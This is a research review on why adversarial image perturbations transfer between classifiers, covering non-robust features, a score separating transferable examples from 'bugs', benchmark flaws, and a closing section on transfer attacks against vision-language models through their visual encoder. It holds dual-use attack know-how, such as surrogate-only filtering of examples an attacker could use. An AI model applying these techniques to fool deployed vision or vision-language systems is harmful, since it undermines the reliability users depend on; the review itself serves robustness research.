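Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that transfer depends on what the target has learned. Different networks learn some of the same non-robust features, which are easily altered patterns, so a perturbation that changes these features for the surrogate also changes them for the target.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-10 to repeat an earlier experiment that trained networks on adversarial images with apparently wrong labels. They altered each training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class, so a picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "truck". A new network trained only on these images classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10%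 for random guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise the labelled classes in ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that target architectures that learned more from such relabelled images were more easily fooled by adversarial examples made on the original network. Measuring the surrogate alone cannot detect this difference between targets.

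Crawford and colleagues argue that only some adversarial examples work this way. They call the others adversarial bugs, blind spots of one particular set of weights. To tell them apart, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting weights and average the copies' outputs, written f̃. Their score is

score = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x_adv)) / ρ

where x is the clean image, x_adv the adversarial one, and JS the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the average distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A score of 1 means that the copies find the adversarial image as different from the original as a real member of the other class would be. A score near 0 means that they barely notice the change, so the example is a bug.

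The table shows the share of successful CIFAR-10 examples that scored below 0.10. The networks were ResNet-50s, and the attack was 100-step PGD aimed at a particular wrong class.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |

For the ordinary network, bugs are most of the successful examples at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255, even though the network and its generalisation gap are the same in every row. At 8/255, more than a third of the examples made on the adversarially trained network still have little effect on its copies. Wang and Farnia used adversarially trained surrogates and the same budget for their L∞ attacks, so regularisation could have improved transfer in those attacks by reducing the number of bugs. They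 didn't measure this, and their attacks were untargeted.

Crawford and colleagues found that SAM reduces the share of bugs at small budgets and that the loss around bugs has sharp minima. The second result fits Gubri and colleagues' finding that SAM improves transfer. But the copies in Crawford and colleagues' experiments had the same architecture and training method as the network under attack, so the scores for SAM describe transfer between SAM-trained networks. An attacker would usually face a target with a different architecture that was trained without SAM.

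The score is itself a measure of transfer, so saying that high-scoring examples transfer explains little without independent evidence for the distinction. Crawford and colleagues offer two checks. First, networks trained on examples deliberately made not to transfer to the copies learned almost nothing, reaching 11.3% accuracy on ordinary test images. Second, random cropping, rotation and similar changes returned 85.7% of these examples to their original class, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples. The second check needs only the surrogate, so an attacker could use it to discard examples that are unlikely to transfer.

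### How the choice of test inflates transfer rates

Even with a fixed surrogate, target and budget, the transfer rate can vary greatly with the attack. In the ResNet-50 experiments by Wang, Ge and colleagues, ten-step FGSM fooled a vision transformer 7.5% of the time, while OPS, which combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, fooled it 90.6% of the time. A correlation between generalisation gap and transfer measured with one of these attacks needn't hold for the other.

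Wang, Ge and colleagues found that many published attacks look better than they are because their inventors compared them with weak alternatives. In the benchmark, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, while an earlier method, VMI-FGSM, averaged 52.7%. Inventors of attacks that transform the image often compared them only with attacks that don't.

The benchmark's averages also need care because they include the success rate on the surrogate. The average is 30.3% for single-step FGSM and 27.7% for the ten-step version. Without the surrogate, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, so the single-step attack's advantage grows from 2.6 to 7.0 percentage points.

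Errors on clean images can also be mistaken for transfer. In the benchmark, the adversarially trained target's error stayed between about 38% and 42% for most of the weaker attacks, which suggests that its errors are mostly on images it would misclassify without an attack. Its 39.7% error on the ten-step FGSM examples is therefore weak evidence that it is easier to fool than VGG-16, which misclassified 36.5%.

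In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a ConvNeXt 8.8% of the time and a vision transformer 3.0% of the time. With a robust Swin transformer as the surrogate, the rates rose to 68.0% and 71.4%. They argue that a perturbation this large can simply damage the image, so high untargeted rates overestimate how much the models have in common.

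Transfer rates were much lower in stricter tests. With OPS and the ordinary ResNet-50, average transfer fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255. A smaller budget weakens any attack, so this drop alone doesn't show that the earlier successes came from damage to the image. Targeted attacks are better evidence, because damage alone is unlikely to make a model predict the attacker's chosen label. At 16/255, targeted transfer averaged 11.7% for OPS and zero for PGD. Testing random perturbations of the same size would help show how much of the robust Swin surrogate's success comes from damage.

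The target's robustness also affects transfer. With PGD at 4/255, examples from the robust Swin fooled a robust vision transformer 13.6% of the time and a robust ConvNeXt 2.2% of the time. But PGD applied directly to those targets succeeded only 42.0% and 14.2% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer rate by this direct success rate, which gives 0.32 and 0.15 and shrinks the difference from sixfold to about twofold. The ConvNeXt is therefore harder to fool partly because it resists PGD in general. This correction requires full access to the target.

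### Transformers and vision-language models

Researchers have rarely tested whether the generalisation gap predicts transfer outside convolutional networks. Li and colleagues calculated gaps for checkpoints of a small vision transformer to choose among them, but didn't compare different transformers by their gaps. Wang, Ge and colleagues attacked eight undefended models, four of them transformers, but reported only attack success. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported clean accuracy and attack success for transformers but no training accuracy, so readers can't calculate the gaps.

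Wang, Zheng and colleagues also studied a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. It has a visual encoder that processes the image, a projector that converts the result into a form the language model can use, and the language model. They changed only the encoder, so transfer in this set-up is between two systems with the same projector and language model.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues used adversarial sensitivity maps to measure what the systems have in common. For each colour value in an image, the map records whether increasing it would raise the loss, lower it, or make almost no difference. The cosine between two maps shows whether two systems are sensitive in the same places. They also recommend surrogates with few sensitive places, arguing that perturbations there are more likely to affect other systems of the same kind. An attacker can check the number of sensitive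 places on the surrogate alone, as with the generalisation gap.

To apply the generalisation gap to a vision-language model, a researcher would first have to decide what to measure. The encoder, projector and language model may each have learned from different data and with different objectives, so there is no single training set on which to measure accuracy for comparison with test accuracy. A researcher could measure the gap on question answering, but the result might depend mostly on the language model, while the attack changes only the image.
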